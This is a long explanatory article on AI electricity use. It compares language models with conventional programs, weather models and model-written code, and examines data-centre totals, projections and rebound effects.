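The two accounting methods can both favour the model for a short chatbot reply, but they give opposite results for a full day of heavy agent use. Hunner (2026), a developer who writes about coding agents, estimates that using 1,300 Wh a day, the same as Couch's median, causes about 715 grams of emissions. That is 1.6% of the average American's daily footprint, or 23 minutes' worth. An agent that saves half an hour of work a day therefore reduces emissions under the whole-footprint method. If only the desktop and monitor count, it would have to save more than 19 hours a day to offset its own electricity.

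### Jobs that a conventional program can do

Tomlinson told UC Irvine (2023) that a chatbot takes the role of a human collaborator, and that "if you compare it to a word processor, it's a train wreck." A model that replaces an ordinary program usually saves no human time, so the comparison depends on how much computation each uses.

For exact tasks such as arithmetic, we can estimate the computing required by counting operations. A processor adds two numbers in one operation. A dense model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token, so if reading a short question and writing the sum takes perhaps 25 tokens, the model needs about 3.5 trillion operations.

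A conventional program needs about 10,000 comparisons to put 1,000 names in alphabetical order, which a desktop can finish in about a millisecond. At 51 W, the desktop uses about 0.05 joules. A language model has to read all the names and write them out again. If each name is three tokens long, writing the list on a busy server at 0.3 joules per token takes 900 joules, or 18,000 times as much, excluding the energy used by the rest of the data centre. Unlike the program, the model can also leave out a name or invent one.

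For a single list, the difference in energy may not matter. The model uses 900 joules (0.25 Wh), as much as the desktop and monitor use in 13 seconds. Someone unfamiliar with spreadsheets could spend longer than that looking for the sort command. If a business sorted a million such lists a day, the program would use about 14 Wh a day and the model 250 kWh.

Web search is harder to judge because a search and a chatbot reply are different products. Google's 2009 figure of about 0.3 Wh per search is close to what a chatbot reply uses now, but it is too old to show what a search uses today. The user's time at the desk probably matters more than the energy used by the search or the reply. A desktop and monitor use about 0.4 Wh during a search that gives the answer in 20 seconds, and 11 Wh during ten minutes of opening pages. A chatbot is unlikely to save energy on the quick search but could easily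 do so on the long one, provided the user doesn't have to open the same pages to check its answer.

### Classifying text

Text classification allows a fairer comparison, because a program can't do it exactly and a small trained model competes with a large general one. Zschache and Hartwig (2025), at the German Environment Agency, measured both energy and accuracy on a real administrative job in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*. They used 378 public statements about where Germany should store its nuclear waste, which officials had sorted into 14 topics. They took half of the statements as training examples and the other 189 as the test, and repeated the experiment with ten different splits.

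The simplest models were linear classifiers, which add up weighted scores for features of a text and choose the topic with the highest total. One version used the frequencies of two- and three-letter sequences. Another used a model with 278 million parameters to turn each text into a sentence embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. The language models, with up to 72 billion parameters, received a description of the task and the list of topics but no examples.

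The linear classifier with sentence embeddings was the most accurate model, and it used less energy than any of the language models. The version with letter sequences used the least energy and was still more accurate than several language models. The least efficient model used more than a million times as much energy as the most efficient one on the same test.

Larger language models were modestly more accurate. Qwen 2.5 72B was the most accurate of them, but Qwen 2.5 7B used a seventh of the energy and its accuracy was only 0.07 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The reasoning models wrote up to 200 extra tokens before choosing a topic, used the most energy, and were less accurate than the ordinary language models.

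Part of the gap arises because a general model has to process its instructions with every text. The task description and the list of topics added 100 to 200 tokens, which made the input two to three times as long. The linear classifier needs no instructions because it was trained for this one task.

The test was uneven because the small models had 189 labelled examples and the language models had none. Zschache and Hartwig acknowledge that training the language models on the same examples might have narrowed the accuracy gap. Newer language models would probably also do better. But in either case, a model with billions of parameters would still use more energy than a linear classifier. The energy gap may be even larger than reported, because the researchers estimated processor energy from rated power, which tends to overstate what the small models use.

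The measurements cover only inference, not the work of labelling the examples. If a person needs a minute for each, the desktop uses about 210 Wh while they label 189 examples. A language model that used 0.1 Wh per text, an illustrative figure, could classify 2,100 texts with the same energy. The general model could therefore use less electricity overall for a few hundred unlabelled letters, but the small model would use far less for a steady stream of tens of thousands.

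The most energy-efficient chip also depends on the job. When a language model wrote only a topic name, the older V100 and A30 GPUs used less energy than the H100. The H100 was more efficient only for the reasoning models, which wrote much more text.

The energy result agrees with an earlier, broader study from 2024 by Luccioni and colleagues, who measured 88 models on 10 tasks and 30 datasets. According to Zschache and Hartwig's summary of that study, large general models used orders of magnitude more energy than small ones built for a single task. In the German experiment, the extra energy did not improve accuracy.

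### Forecasting the weather

A learned model can also use much less energy and computing than a conventional program, if the conventional program does enough computation. A numerical weather forecast divides the atmosphere into millions of cells and solves equations for the wind, temperature and moisture in each, advancing a few minutes at a time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now also runs AIFS, an AI system (not a language model) that learned from about 40 years of past weather. AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later, so a ten-day forecast takes only 40 steps.

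The AI weather model AIFS went into operation in February 2025. According to ECMWF (2025), it uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than the physics-based system and does better on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, with gains of up to 20%. ECMWF gives the same energy ratio for a later version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather.

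Slides by Chantry (2025), who leads the centre's machine-learning strategy, also give a much larger ratio. A physics-based forecast takes 180,000 "system billing units" and an AI forecast takes 0.3, a ratio of 600,000. These units measure computer time for accounting purposes. The slides put the energy saving at about 1,000-fold, while the time needed falls only from about 30 minutes to 3.

The University of Toronto's *AI used to ‘democratize’ how we predict the weather* reports that Aardvark Weather, an AI forecasting model that the university's researchers helped develop, runs on an ordinary desktop or laptop and produces results comparable to those of traditional methods with about a thousandth of the computing power.

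Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the first generation of AI weather models tended to produce overly smooth forecasts, without the small-scale features of real weather. Such a forecast can have a low average error and still miss a small, violent storm.

Including training doesn't change the result much. *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* (Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI models use 21 to 1,273 times less energy than a physics-based model over a year of forecasting, with training included. Even at the low end, training and a year of AI forecasts together take as much energy as 17 days of physics-based forecasting, so the AI model saves more energy than its training used within that time. The paper limits its conclusion to low-resolution forecasts.

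Producing the data that AI weather models learn from took far more computing. Most of them use ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made with a physics-based model. Chantry estimates that producing it once took 15 billion billing units of computing, about as much as 83,000 physics-based forecasts, or 57 years of forecasts at four a day. Many weather models share the dataset, so it would be unfair to assign all of that computing to one AI system. But without decades of simulation, these models would have had much less to learn from.

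Each new forecast also needs an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere as its starting point. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan note in an ECMWF newsletter that the vast majority of AI weather systems rely on the centre's conventional analysis for this, which combines new observations with a physics-based model. The 1,000-fold figure excludes the energy used for the analysis. If the analysis took a tenth as much energy as a conventional forecast, a share chosen only for illustration, replacing the forecast with AI would cut the total about 11-fold. ECMWF runs AIFS alongside its physics-based system, so for now the AI forecasts add a little to the centre's own electricity use.

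## Whether a general model is an efficient layer between people and computers

The first programmers wrote numeric instructions for the processor. Compilers, which translate readable code into those instructions, let people write in languages such as C, and later languages handled details such as memory management. In *How AI Raises the Bar for Developers* (Communications of the ACM), the software engineer Siddhartha Rai argues that AI is the next such step, in which programmers will describe what they need and a model will write the code. Rai expects that some people will still write efficient programs by hand.

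*AI as the Next Abstraction Layer*, an essay, makes a similar case. It accepts that such software may run less efficiently but predicts that it will be much cheaper to develop. It also predicts that using a model to write code will scale much better than using it to do the job directly.

Bowley argues in *Why AI won’t work as a software development abstraction* that if prompts replaced source code, a model would have to regenerate the whole program after each change. Bowley estimates that regenerating 500,000 lines would take days and cost thousands. Machines would then do the work people do now, but far less efficiently.

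The energy would also be substantial. If a line averages ten tokens, the code has 5 million tokens. Writing them once would take about 10 kWh at the rate Couch assumed for output tokens. Based on Hausfather's logs, the total would be about 66 kWh, because agents also reread a lot of text while they work. That is almost a quarter of what an average US home desktop and monitor use in a year. But Bowley's objection applies to an extreme version of the idea, since coding agents normally edit only the parts of a program that need to change.

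### The objection step by step

The general case against AI as a layer has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A general model runs all its active parameters for every token, however simple the request.
2. A conventional program does only the steps its task needs.
3. Routing ordinary computing through a model therefore multiplies its cost.

The first premise is true of any one model, which does about as much computation for a token in the answer to 2 + 2 as for one in a proof. Sending easy requests to a smaller model reduces this computation, but even a model with 1 billion parameters does 2 billion operations per token.

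The second premise describes an ideal program. Real programs do a lot of unnecessary work, partly because programmers choose convenient languages over fast ones.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the model runs every time someone does the job, which is true of only some designs.

### What convenience costs in programming languages

In *Ranking Programming Languages by Energy Efficiency* (2021), Pereira, Couto and colleagues published the best-known measurements of energy use by programming language. They took the fastest available solutions to ten small programming problems in up to 27 languages and measured their energy use with counters built into the processor. These are some of the results, relative to C.

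| Language | Energy | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rust | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| C++ | 1.34 | 1.56 |
| Java | 1.98 | 1.89 |
| JavaScript | 4.45 | 6.52 |
| TypeScript | 21.50 | 46.20 |
| Python | 75.88 | 71.90 |

Speakers at industry conferences have used this ranking to argue for switching languages to save energy. Van Kempen, Kwon and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation in *It's Not Easy Being Green*. When they limited every program to one processor core at a fixed speed, the power draw was about 190 W in every language, so energy use depended only on how long the program ran.

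They also traced several odd results to the programs rather than the languages. Any JavaScript program is also a valid TypeScript program, so the two languages should perform alike. But on one problem the TypeScript solution used a single core while the JavaScript solution used an average of 28. The whole gap between C and C++ came from one text-search problem, where the C++ solution used a slower library.

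The dispute is mostly about the cause of the differences. Pereira and colleagues themselves wrote that a language's performance depends on its compiler and libraries. *Energy Efficiency of Programming Languages*, a page from The Computer Language Benchmarks Game, which supplied the test programs, questions whether they ever claimed otherwise. The page also calls the programs "tiny-tiny", and their size is a good reason not to apply the exact ratios to large applications.

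Python still uses far more energy than C. Green Coding's *Energy Efficiency of programming languages*, which repeated the comparison in 2024, found that Python had improved by about 18%, and reports that programmers still argue over whether it is 48 or 75 times worse than C. However, better software for running a program can reduce this kind of penalty without changing the program. Van Kempen and colleagues found that a faster system for running Lua programs cut their running time and energy use about fivefold.

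The precedent supports the claim that people will accept a large increase in energy use for convenience. But for a simple job such as sorting 1,000 names, a language model uses about 18,000 times as much energy as a conventional program, according to the earlier estimate.

Compilers are a closer precedent for a model that writes code, because a compiler runs once and the finished program then runs without it.

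### When the model does the job every time

Some experimental systems use a model instead of ordinary software to produce what appears on screen. *Simulating a neural operating system with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* (Shin, Eslami and Sewak, 2025) describes a Google prototype that looks like a desktop operating system. Each time the user clicks, the system sends the model a fixed set of design rules and a description of what was clicked, and the model writes the next screen as web-page code.

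Suppose generating each screen takes 0.24 Wh, Google's 2025 figure for a median text prompt. Someone who clicks every ten seconds would use 86 Wh an hour in the data centre, more than the 67 Wh that the desktop and monitor use. The true figure could be lower, because Flash-Lite is a small model, or higher, because the code for a screen may be longer than a chat reply.

Unlike ordinary software, the prototype can by default show different contents when a user opens the same folder twice. Shin and colleagues therefore added an option to store each screen and show the stored copy when the user returns, which also avoids another call to the model.

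Anthropic built a similar demonstration called "Imagine with Claude". The model generates the necessary code at every interaction, according to heise online's *AI desktop in Anthropic's browser*.

Other systems generate the screen image directly, without writing code. For *NeuralOS*, Rivard, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on recordings of a simple Linux desktop with four applications. One part tracks what is open, and another draws each frame in response to the mouse and keyboard. The model produces 18 frames a second at 512 × 384 pixels on one H100.

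An H100 can draw 700 W, about ten times as much as the desktop and monitor together, not counting the rest of the server. The picture has less than a tenth as many pixels as a full-HD screen. A full-HD screen showing 60 frames a second would need 35 times as many pixels per second.

NeuralOS is also unreliable. It correctly predicted 37.7% of major screen changes, such as an application opening, although some of its errors may have been only in timing. When a user created a folder, closed the window and came back 256 frames later, the folder was still there 62% of the time.

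In *Neural Computers* (2026), Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues go further and propose to "make the model itself the running computer". The researchers, from Meta and the Saudi university KAUST, adapted a video model to imitate a text terminal and a graphical desktop. Training two terminal versions took about 15,000 and 7,000 GPU-hours, and one full training run of the desktop version took about 23,000. If each GPU drew 700 W, together they would have used about 32 MWh, as much as an average home desktop and monitor use in 109 years.

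The terminal model answered 4% of simple arithmetic problems correctly. More detailed prompts raised its score to 83%, but the researchers don't take this as evidence that it had learned arithmetic, because such prompts can contain strong hints or even the answer. The model was much better at displaying a result than at calculating one, and a conventional processor can do the calculation in a single operation.

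These are research prototypes, and their computing needs will probably fall. Companies are also working on the idea. Runway's *Introducing Solaris* presents a model that generates apps and websites frame by frame as people use them. World Labs' *RTFM* (2025), which generates scenes that users can explore, also needs one H100 to run at interactive speed. For now, such systems are the clearest case of the waste the objection describes, because the model must run continuously even when the user only moves the mouse.

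### When the model writes a program

A model can also write an interface once, and the browser can then run it. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which the model creates the interface along with the content. According to Google Research's *Generative UI*, the model can call tools for information, then writes a web page and sends it to the user's browser. The user can then press buttons and move sliders without calling the model again, as long as the page contains the code for those controls.

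Generated interfaces are already in use. Anthropic brought interactive visuals to ordinary Claude chats in March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic’s Claude gets interactive visuals to enhance learning*, 2026). *Generative UI is Future*, a talk by Wangzuo (2026) for the web standards body W3C, lists quality, token cost and speed as the drawbacks of such interfaces. Having the model choose from ready-made components instead of writing everything from scratch can reduce the work.

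Whether writing a program saves energy depends on how often people will use it. If a model does the job *n* times, the total is:

n × energy per model call

If the model writes a program that then does the job *n* times, the total is:

energy to write the program + n × energy per program run

The two totals are equal when:

n = energy to write the program ÷ (energy per model call − energy per program run)

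Couch's median coding session used an estimated 41 Wh, and a typical chatbot reply uses about 0.3 Wh. If the program runs for a tenth of a second on an average desktop, each run uses about 5 joules, or 0.0014 Wh. The number of uses needed for the program to match the chatbot's total energy use is then n = 41 ÷ (0.3 − 0.0014), or roughly 140. Someone who does the job every working day would pass that point in about seven months.

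The three figures cover different parts of the energy use, so the result is only a rough guide. The 41 Wh is an estimate from token counts and a deliberately pessimistic energy rate. The 0.3 Wh covers a data centre's energy for a short reply, probably from a different model. The 5 joules cover only the desktop, without its monitor, while the program runs.

The answer depends far less on the energy used to run the program than on the other two figures. If the program used ten times as much energy, the answer would rise only from 137 to 143.

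| Case | Energy to write the program | Energy per model call | Uses to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch's median session | 41 Wh | 0.3 Wh | 140 |
| The same session at the lower energy rate | 21 Wh | 0.3 Wh | 70 |
| A short program written in one long reply | 3.9 Wh | 0.3 Wh | 13 |
| Hausfather's median session | 600 Wh | 0.3 Wh | 2,000 |
| A job that needs a long reasoning reply each time | 41 Wh | 3.9 Wh | 11 |

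If someone also spends half an hour at the desktop supervising the 41 Wh session, the total rises to about 75 Wh and the break-even point to about 250 uses. Every later revision that takes another 41 Wh adds about 140 uses to the break-even point. A program whose requirements change every week may therefore never save as much energy as it took to write and revise, which is a more modest version of Bowley's point.

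The formula also assumes that the program uses less energy per run than the model. In weather forecasting, the conventional program uses more, so it would never break even.

### How efficient is AI-written code?

A program written by a model may use more energy than one written by a person. Islam, Jonnala and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs*, tested 20 models on 878 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. They gave each model up to 25 attempts to produce a correct solution, then measured how much energy the solution used when it ran.

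The best model's code used about 1.17 times as much energy as the human solutions, and the worst models' code used more than twice as much. On some kinds of problem, the ratio reached about 450. The human solutions were the most efficient ones from the site's discussion forum, which makes this a much harder test than a comparison with an average programmer's code.

Those models are now old. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) measured the running time of 9,455 correct solutions from 13 newer models in seven languages. Code from the other models took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long to run as code from GPT-6 Astra on LeetCode problems, and 1.2 to 3.6 times as long on heavier computing tasks. The models that cost the most per correct solution didn't write faster code. These comparisons are only between models, so they don't show whether the gap with skilled programmers has closed.

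Asking a model to improve its own code doesn't reliably help. *Green Code or Costly Code?* (Emami, Weigell and colleagues, October 2026) tested 11 open models on 1,000 LeetCode problems, with four settings for each model. The model wrote a solution, then revised it over five rounds using measurements of how much time and memory each line used.

The models used 0.47 to 6.50 MJ for the whole set, or 0.13 to 1.8 Wh per problem. Many of the solutions were wrong, and dividing the total energy by the number of problems solved gives about 0.45 to 3.8 Wh per correct solution.

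In 38 of the 44 combinations of model and settings, the AI's final code used 6% to 638% more energy than the human reference. Revisions reduced the code's energy use in 34 of the 44, but the average reduction was 0.09 joules per run, while the average gap from the human code was 0.36 joules. In the six combinations where the AI's code used slightly less energy than the human code, recovering the energy spent on writing it would take a median of about 210,000 runs. Three of those six solved fewer than 13% of the problems.

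The smallest Ministral model's code ran about 5% faster than the human solutions but used several times as much energy. This is hard to reconcile with van Kempen and colleagues' finding that energy use follows running time, unless the model's code used more processor cores or the two averages cover different sets of problems.

The study also leaves out the energy a person uses while writing the reference solution. As Emami and colleagues point out, including it couldn't change the long-run result for the 38 combinations whose code uses more energy on every run. It could change the result for code that runs only a few times. At 67 Wh an hour, a person who takes ten minutes to write a solution uses 11 Wh at the desk, several times what the models used.

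The figures of 210,000 runs and 140 uses come from different comparisons. Emami and colleagues compare two programs, and even in the best cases the AI's program saves only 0.02 to 0.06 joules per run. Replacing a 0.3 Wh model call with a program saves more than 1,000 joules each time. Even the least efficient code in the study used only about 1.7 joules per run, so a badly written program still uses far less energy than a model call.

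Inefficient code matters more in software that runs very often. An extra 0.36 joules per run adds up to 100 kWh over a billion runs. Using a few watt-hours to improve such a program would be worthwhile if the changes actually reduced its energy use.

Emami and colleagues cite earlier work by Coignion, Quinton and Rouvoy that compared optimised code with the model's first attempt instead of a human solution. The break-even point ranged from under 100 runs to more than 200,000. It was lowest when the first attempt was very inefficient, as with one program whose energy use optimisation cut from 318 joules to 2.6.

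Models can sometimes beat a compiler's automatic optimisation as well. In *Large Language Models for Energy-Efficient Code*, Peng, Gupte and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite six small C++ programs. For three of them, the model's best version used less energy than the compiler's. For one program, the original used 31 joules, the compiler's version 57, and the model's versions from 15 to 342. Programmers therefore need to measure a rewrite's energy use before keeping it.

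### When the model calls other programs

A model can also work out what someone wants and hand the computing to an existing program. Python programmers have done something similar for years by multiplying large tables of numbers with NumPy, a library whose core is written in faster languages. In a test by van Kempen and colleagues, Python with NumPy used 44 times less energy than a simple C++ program for the same multiplication. A layer that uses a lot of energy can therefore be efficient overall if it passes the heavy computing to a better-suited program.

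The same approach would help with the list of 1,000 names. Writing out the sorted list takes a model about 900 joules. If the names are in a file, the model can write a 30-token command to sort them, which takes about 9 joules at the same rate, and running the sort takes about 0.05 joules. This also removes the risk that the model will leave out a name.

However, the saving disappears if the model has to read too much before it writes the command. A Claude Code session starts with almost 20,000 tokens. At the lower of the two rates applied to Couch's log, reading them takes about 4 Wh (14,000 joules) the first time and about 1,400 joules from the cache. The comparison is rough because the 900-joule figure is for a smaller model than those rates. Still, using a full coding agent to sort one list could easily take more energy than having a smaller model write the list out.

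An assistant that calls tools still uses its model each time it repeats a job. Asking for the same report every morning, for example, takes at least one model call a day. If the assistant instead sets up a scheduled program, the report can run without the model until something needs to change.

### Requests that have no program

The main reply to the objection is that many requests have no existing program to compare with. Rai gives the example of sorting. The method is easy to write, but someone still has to work out which records to sort, where they are and what the result is for. Much of that information is in scattered documents or in people's heads.

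Suppose a landlord wants to search a year of emails for tenants who have complained about their heating more than once. A search for the word "heating" would miss an email that says the flat is freezing, and writing a custom program would make little sense for a question the landlord may never ask again. Reading the emails might take a person 20 minutes, during which the desktop and monitor use 22 Wh. If the emails total 10,000 tokens, a model could answer using about 2.5 Wh, by Epoch AI's 2025 estimate.

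The same is true of some jobs that a program could do. If a job will come up only 20 times, calling a model each time takes about 6 Wh in total, much less than the 41 Wh used by a session to write a program for it. A general model is therefore most efficient for varied requests that each come up rarely, and least efficient for simple, identical requests that come up thousands of times a day.

But without a model, the landlord might not have read the emails at all. In that case the full 2.5 Wh adds to total electricity use, though the answer may be well worth having. Cheaper software also increases electricity use, because people will commission programs that nobody would have paid for before. *AI as the Next Abstraction Layer* predicts that AI will consume GPU capacity as increasingly complex web pages consumed the faster processors of the early 2000s.

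## Total electricity and spending on personal computers and on AI

Computers and monitors in US homes used about 26 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, according to Urban and Roth. Desktops used 16.3 TWh of that, monitors 5.2 TWh and portable computers 4.9 TWh. The total is an average of 3 GW over the year, or 0.6% of the country's electricity. These figures exclude computers in offices and schools.

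The European Commission estimates that personal computers in the EU used 19 TWh in 2020, including office machines but excluding monitors and active use. Its rough allowance for active use would raise the figure to about 48 TWh, an average of 5.4 GW.

### Data centres and the part that runs AI

*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts the electricity use of all data centres worldwide at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year. The IEA's earlier *Energy demand from AI* estimated 415 TWh for 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Much of this electricity is for work unrelated to AI, such as storing files, streaming video and running websites.

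Projected growth rates allow a rough estimate of AI's share of data-centre electricity use. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of IEA slides, projects that electricity use will triple at AI-focused data centres between 2025 and 2030 and rise by 40% at conventional ones. The IEA expects all data centres together to use 950 TWh in 2030. For these figures to be consistent, AI-focused centres must have used about 170 TWh in 2025, or between 150 and 190 TWh if we allow for rounding in "triple". An annual total of 170 TWh is an average of 19 GW, roughly six times what computers and monitors use in US homes and a little over a third of the total for data centres. It only approximates AI's electricity use, because some AI runs in conventional data centres.

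*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026) estimates that US data centres, excluding cryptocurrency mining, used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. That is an average of 22 GW, about seven times the figure for home computers and monitors. Ostrovsky estimates that AI alone accounted for a few percent of US electricity by mid-2026. One percent of US electricity is an average of about 5 GW.

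These totals, like the estimates for home computers, come from models. Smith and colleagues start from the number of servers manufacturers ship, then make assumptions about how much power each draws and how long it lasts. Their latest estimates for past years are slightly lower than their previous ones, mainly because reported GPU shipments for 2023 and 2024 were revised down and because they changed their assumptions about inference servers. The US Energy Information Administration has only recently started testing its own survey, through voluntary pilot studies covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026).

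### Capacity and average use

Ostrovsky estimates that AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, comparable to New York state's peak demand. According to the IEA, AI-focused data centres used 170 TWh of electricity in 2025, 50% more than in 2024. If their use grew by another 50% in 2026, they would draw an average of 29 GW, which is consistent with Ostrovsky's estimate.

News reports about data centres usually give their capacity, the most power a site can supply, but average use can be much lower. In their main projection for 2030, Smith and colleagues assume that an AI server draws 20% of its rated power when idle, and that servers doing inference use 20% of their computing capability on average. If power rises linearly from idle to full load, such a server averages 36% of its rated power. A gigawatt of these servers would then use 3.2 TWh a year, compared with 8.8 TWh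 at full power. Servers used for training, at 80% utilisation, would average 84% of rated power.

Low utilisation also makes each computation less efficient. A server that draws 36% of its full power to do 20% of its maximum work uses 1.8 times as much energy per operation as it would at full load.

These assumptions strongly affect the national total. Smith and colleagues project that US data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, but 782 TWh if inference servers' idle power and utilisation are both 30%. No other single change they tested made as much difference. The projection is 521 TWh with all the low assumptions combined and 843 TWh with all the high ones.

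Ostrovsky says that US AI data centres could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Running constantly at that level, they would use 876 TWh a year, which is above Smith and colleagues' range for data centres of every kind. If 100 GW is their capacity and they use 60% of it on average, the total is 526 TWh, which is within the range.

| Projection | What it covers | Result |
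|---|---|---|
| IEA | World, all data centres, 2030 | 950 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues | US, all data centres, 2030 | 649 TWh (521–843), or 11.8% of US electricity |
| EPRI | US, all data centres, 2030 | 9–17% of US electricity |
| EIA | US, servers alone, 2050 | 446–818 TWh |

Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports a newer IEA projection, from November 2026, that data centres will use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies. EPRI, a US electricity research institute, gives its range in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026).

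The lowest projection is in the EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026). Adding 50% for cooling and other equipment brings its low case for 2050 to only 669 TWh, close to what Smith and colleagues expect for 2030. These projections differ too much to support precise claims about AI's future electricity use.

### How small prompts and large totals fit together

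Chatbot prompts account for very little of the total. ChatGPT reportedly received 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025. At OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh each, a year of queries at that rate would use 0.31 TWh, about 0.2% of the estimated electricity use of AI-focused data centres. Using Microsoft's mean of 0.73 Wh, which allows for uneven demand and spare machines, raises this to 0.67 TWh. If the number of queries also tripled, as the IEA reports major providers' active users did over the past year, the total would be 2 TWh.

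| Use | Electricity per year | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2.5 billion queries a day at 0.34 Wh | 0.31 TWh | 35 MW |
| The same queries at 0.73 Wh | 0.67 TWh | 76 MW |
| All conventional web searches, if done as simple AI text queries | under 4 TWh | under 0.5 GW |
| Ten million people using coding agents as much as Hausfather | 11 TWh | 1.3 GW |
| Computers and monitors in US homes, 2024 | 26 TWh | 3 GW |
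| AI-focused data centres worldwide, 2025 | about 170 TWh | 19 GW |
| All data centres worldwide, 2025 | 485 TWh | 55 GW |

The figure for web searches is the IEA's. Ten million heavy agent users is an invented number.

Kauf points out that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. A rough calculation supports this. If a reply that takes a minute to read uses 0.3 Wh, the 485 TWh used by all data centres could generate enough text for about six billion adults to read for more than 12 hours a day each. The 170 TWh used by AI-focused centres would be enough for more than four hours a day. Short replies that people read therefore cannot account for the total.

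Agents and reasoning models account for part of the gap. The IEA says that reasoning, agentic tasks and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text. But even ten million people using agents as heavily as Hausfather does would account for only about 6% of the estimated total for AI-focused data centres. Businesses also run agents automatically, and logs from individual users don't capture that use.

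Generating a video clip uses an estimated 12 to 550 Wh, based on Chung and colleagues' measurements multiplied by 1.7 to account for the rest of the data centre. At a hundred million clips a day, which is also an invented number, video generation would use between about 0.45 and 20 TWh a year.

Training and research probably account for a large part of the rest. According to Ostrovsky, the final training run for xAI's Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, and final runs are only a small part of development.

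By a rough estimate, most of Anthropic's data-centre capacity may go to work other than answering users. The check on Couch's estimates in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* put the company's inference at about 85 MW, or about 8% of its total capacity of more than 1 GW. The actual share may be higher, because subscribers can get more tokens per dollar than the list prices used in the estimate imply. Some of the remaining capacity may also have been idle.

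AI-focused centres also run services that few people think of as AI, such as sorting photos and subtitling videos. No company has published a full breakdown, so the size of each part is uncertain. The small per-prompt figures are consistent with the large totals because they mostly measure different work.

### More efficient chips and more computing

AI chips do far more arithmetic per joule than they did ten years ago. Hausfather, in the article reposted by Skeptical Science, cites Epoch AI for a roughly 150-fold improvement since 2016, with efficiency doubling about every two years. Doubling every two years for a decade would give only a 32-fold improvement, so the 150-fold figure probably includes the move to lower precision. Hausfather says that Nvidia's B300, at its lowest precision, uses about a quarter as much energy per operation as the H100 from 2022.

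These are peak figures, and chips usually perform well below them during inference. But better models and software can save more energy than new chips do. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If chip efficiency doubles every two years, better chips account for a factor of only 1.4 a year, and software, smaller models and lower precision must account for the remaining factor of about seven.

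AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, even though energy per task fell at least tenfold. If the mix of work had stayed the same, they would have done at least 15 times as many tasks. The number of users tripled, so each user would have run at least five times as many. In practice, some of the growth in electricity use came from longer tasks and from training.

Hausfather calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Economists call the general effect rebound, in which cheaper use leads to more use and cancels some of the saving. In the Jevons paradox, use increases so much that total consumption rises.

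The evidence for such a large rebound in AI is suggestive but weak. Efficiency and use have risen together, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Hausfather estimates that eight weeks of coding-agent use would have taken 950 kWh on 2020 hardware, compared with 170 kWh today. But nobody could have used Claude Code in 2020 at any price, so much of the growth must come from models being able to do new things. Ostrovsky also argues that larger and more capable models attract more customers and outweigh the efficiency savings.

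A better test would hold a model's abilities constant, lower its price and measure how much more people used it. If energy per task halved and use less than doubled, total energy use would fall.

AI may also affect energy use outside data centres. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. It also says known uses of AI, such as improving industrial processes, could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by then, if companies overcome barriers to adopting them.

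### Why personal computers used less

Personal computers also became more efficient, but their total electricity use fell. In the EU, it fell from 31 TWh in 2010 to 19 TWh in 2020. In US homes, computers and monitors used 45 TWh in 2020 and 26 TWh in 2024. However, 2020 was a pandemic year, and the estimated fall in computers' power draw depends on old tests.

In the countries now in the EU, the total energy used by personal computers changed little between 1990 and 2020, because the number of computers grew more than sixfold while the energy used by each fell by nearly the same factor. In 1990, these countries had 55 million personal computers that used 17 TWh, or about 310 kWh each. By 2020, they had 349 million, which used about 54 kWh each.

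The European Commission attributes the fall mainly to people replacing desktops with laptops, and later laptops with tablets. Each step cut electricity use by about two-thirds. Laptop technology also made desktops more efficient. The Commission says its own 2013 efficiency rules saved no electricity, because computers were already more efficient than the rules required.

One likely reason for the difference from AI is that a person can use only so many computers at once. US homes already average about 1.5 desktop and portable computers, and a more efficient laptop doesn't give people more time to use it. When a home computer finishes a job sooner, it usually sits idle. A data centre can use the freed capacity for another customer or a training run, and agents can keep working while their users sleep.

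Makers of portable computers also had a strong reason to save energy, because short battery life is a problem for owners. Games consoles plug into the wall, and their electricity use in US homes rose by about 10% between 2020 and 2024. Urban and Roth attribute this largely to newer consoles drawing more power.

Some computing has also moved from personal computers to data centres. People now stream video and edit documents stored there, and household totals leave out the electricity this uses. Part of the improvement in personal computers therefore comes from this shift. AI features that run on the device could move some of the computing back, but Urban and Roth say it isn't yet clear whether these features will noticeably affect home electricity use.

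### Electricity's share of the cost

People in the EU spent about €66 billion buying personal computers in 2020 and €4 billion on electricity for them, so electricity made up about 6% of the total. If active use raises electricity consumption by 150%, electricity spending rises to €10 billion and its share to 13%.

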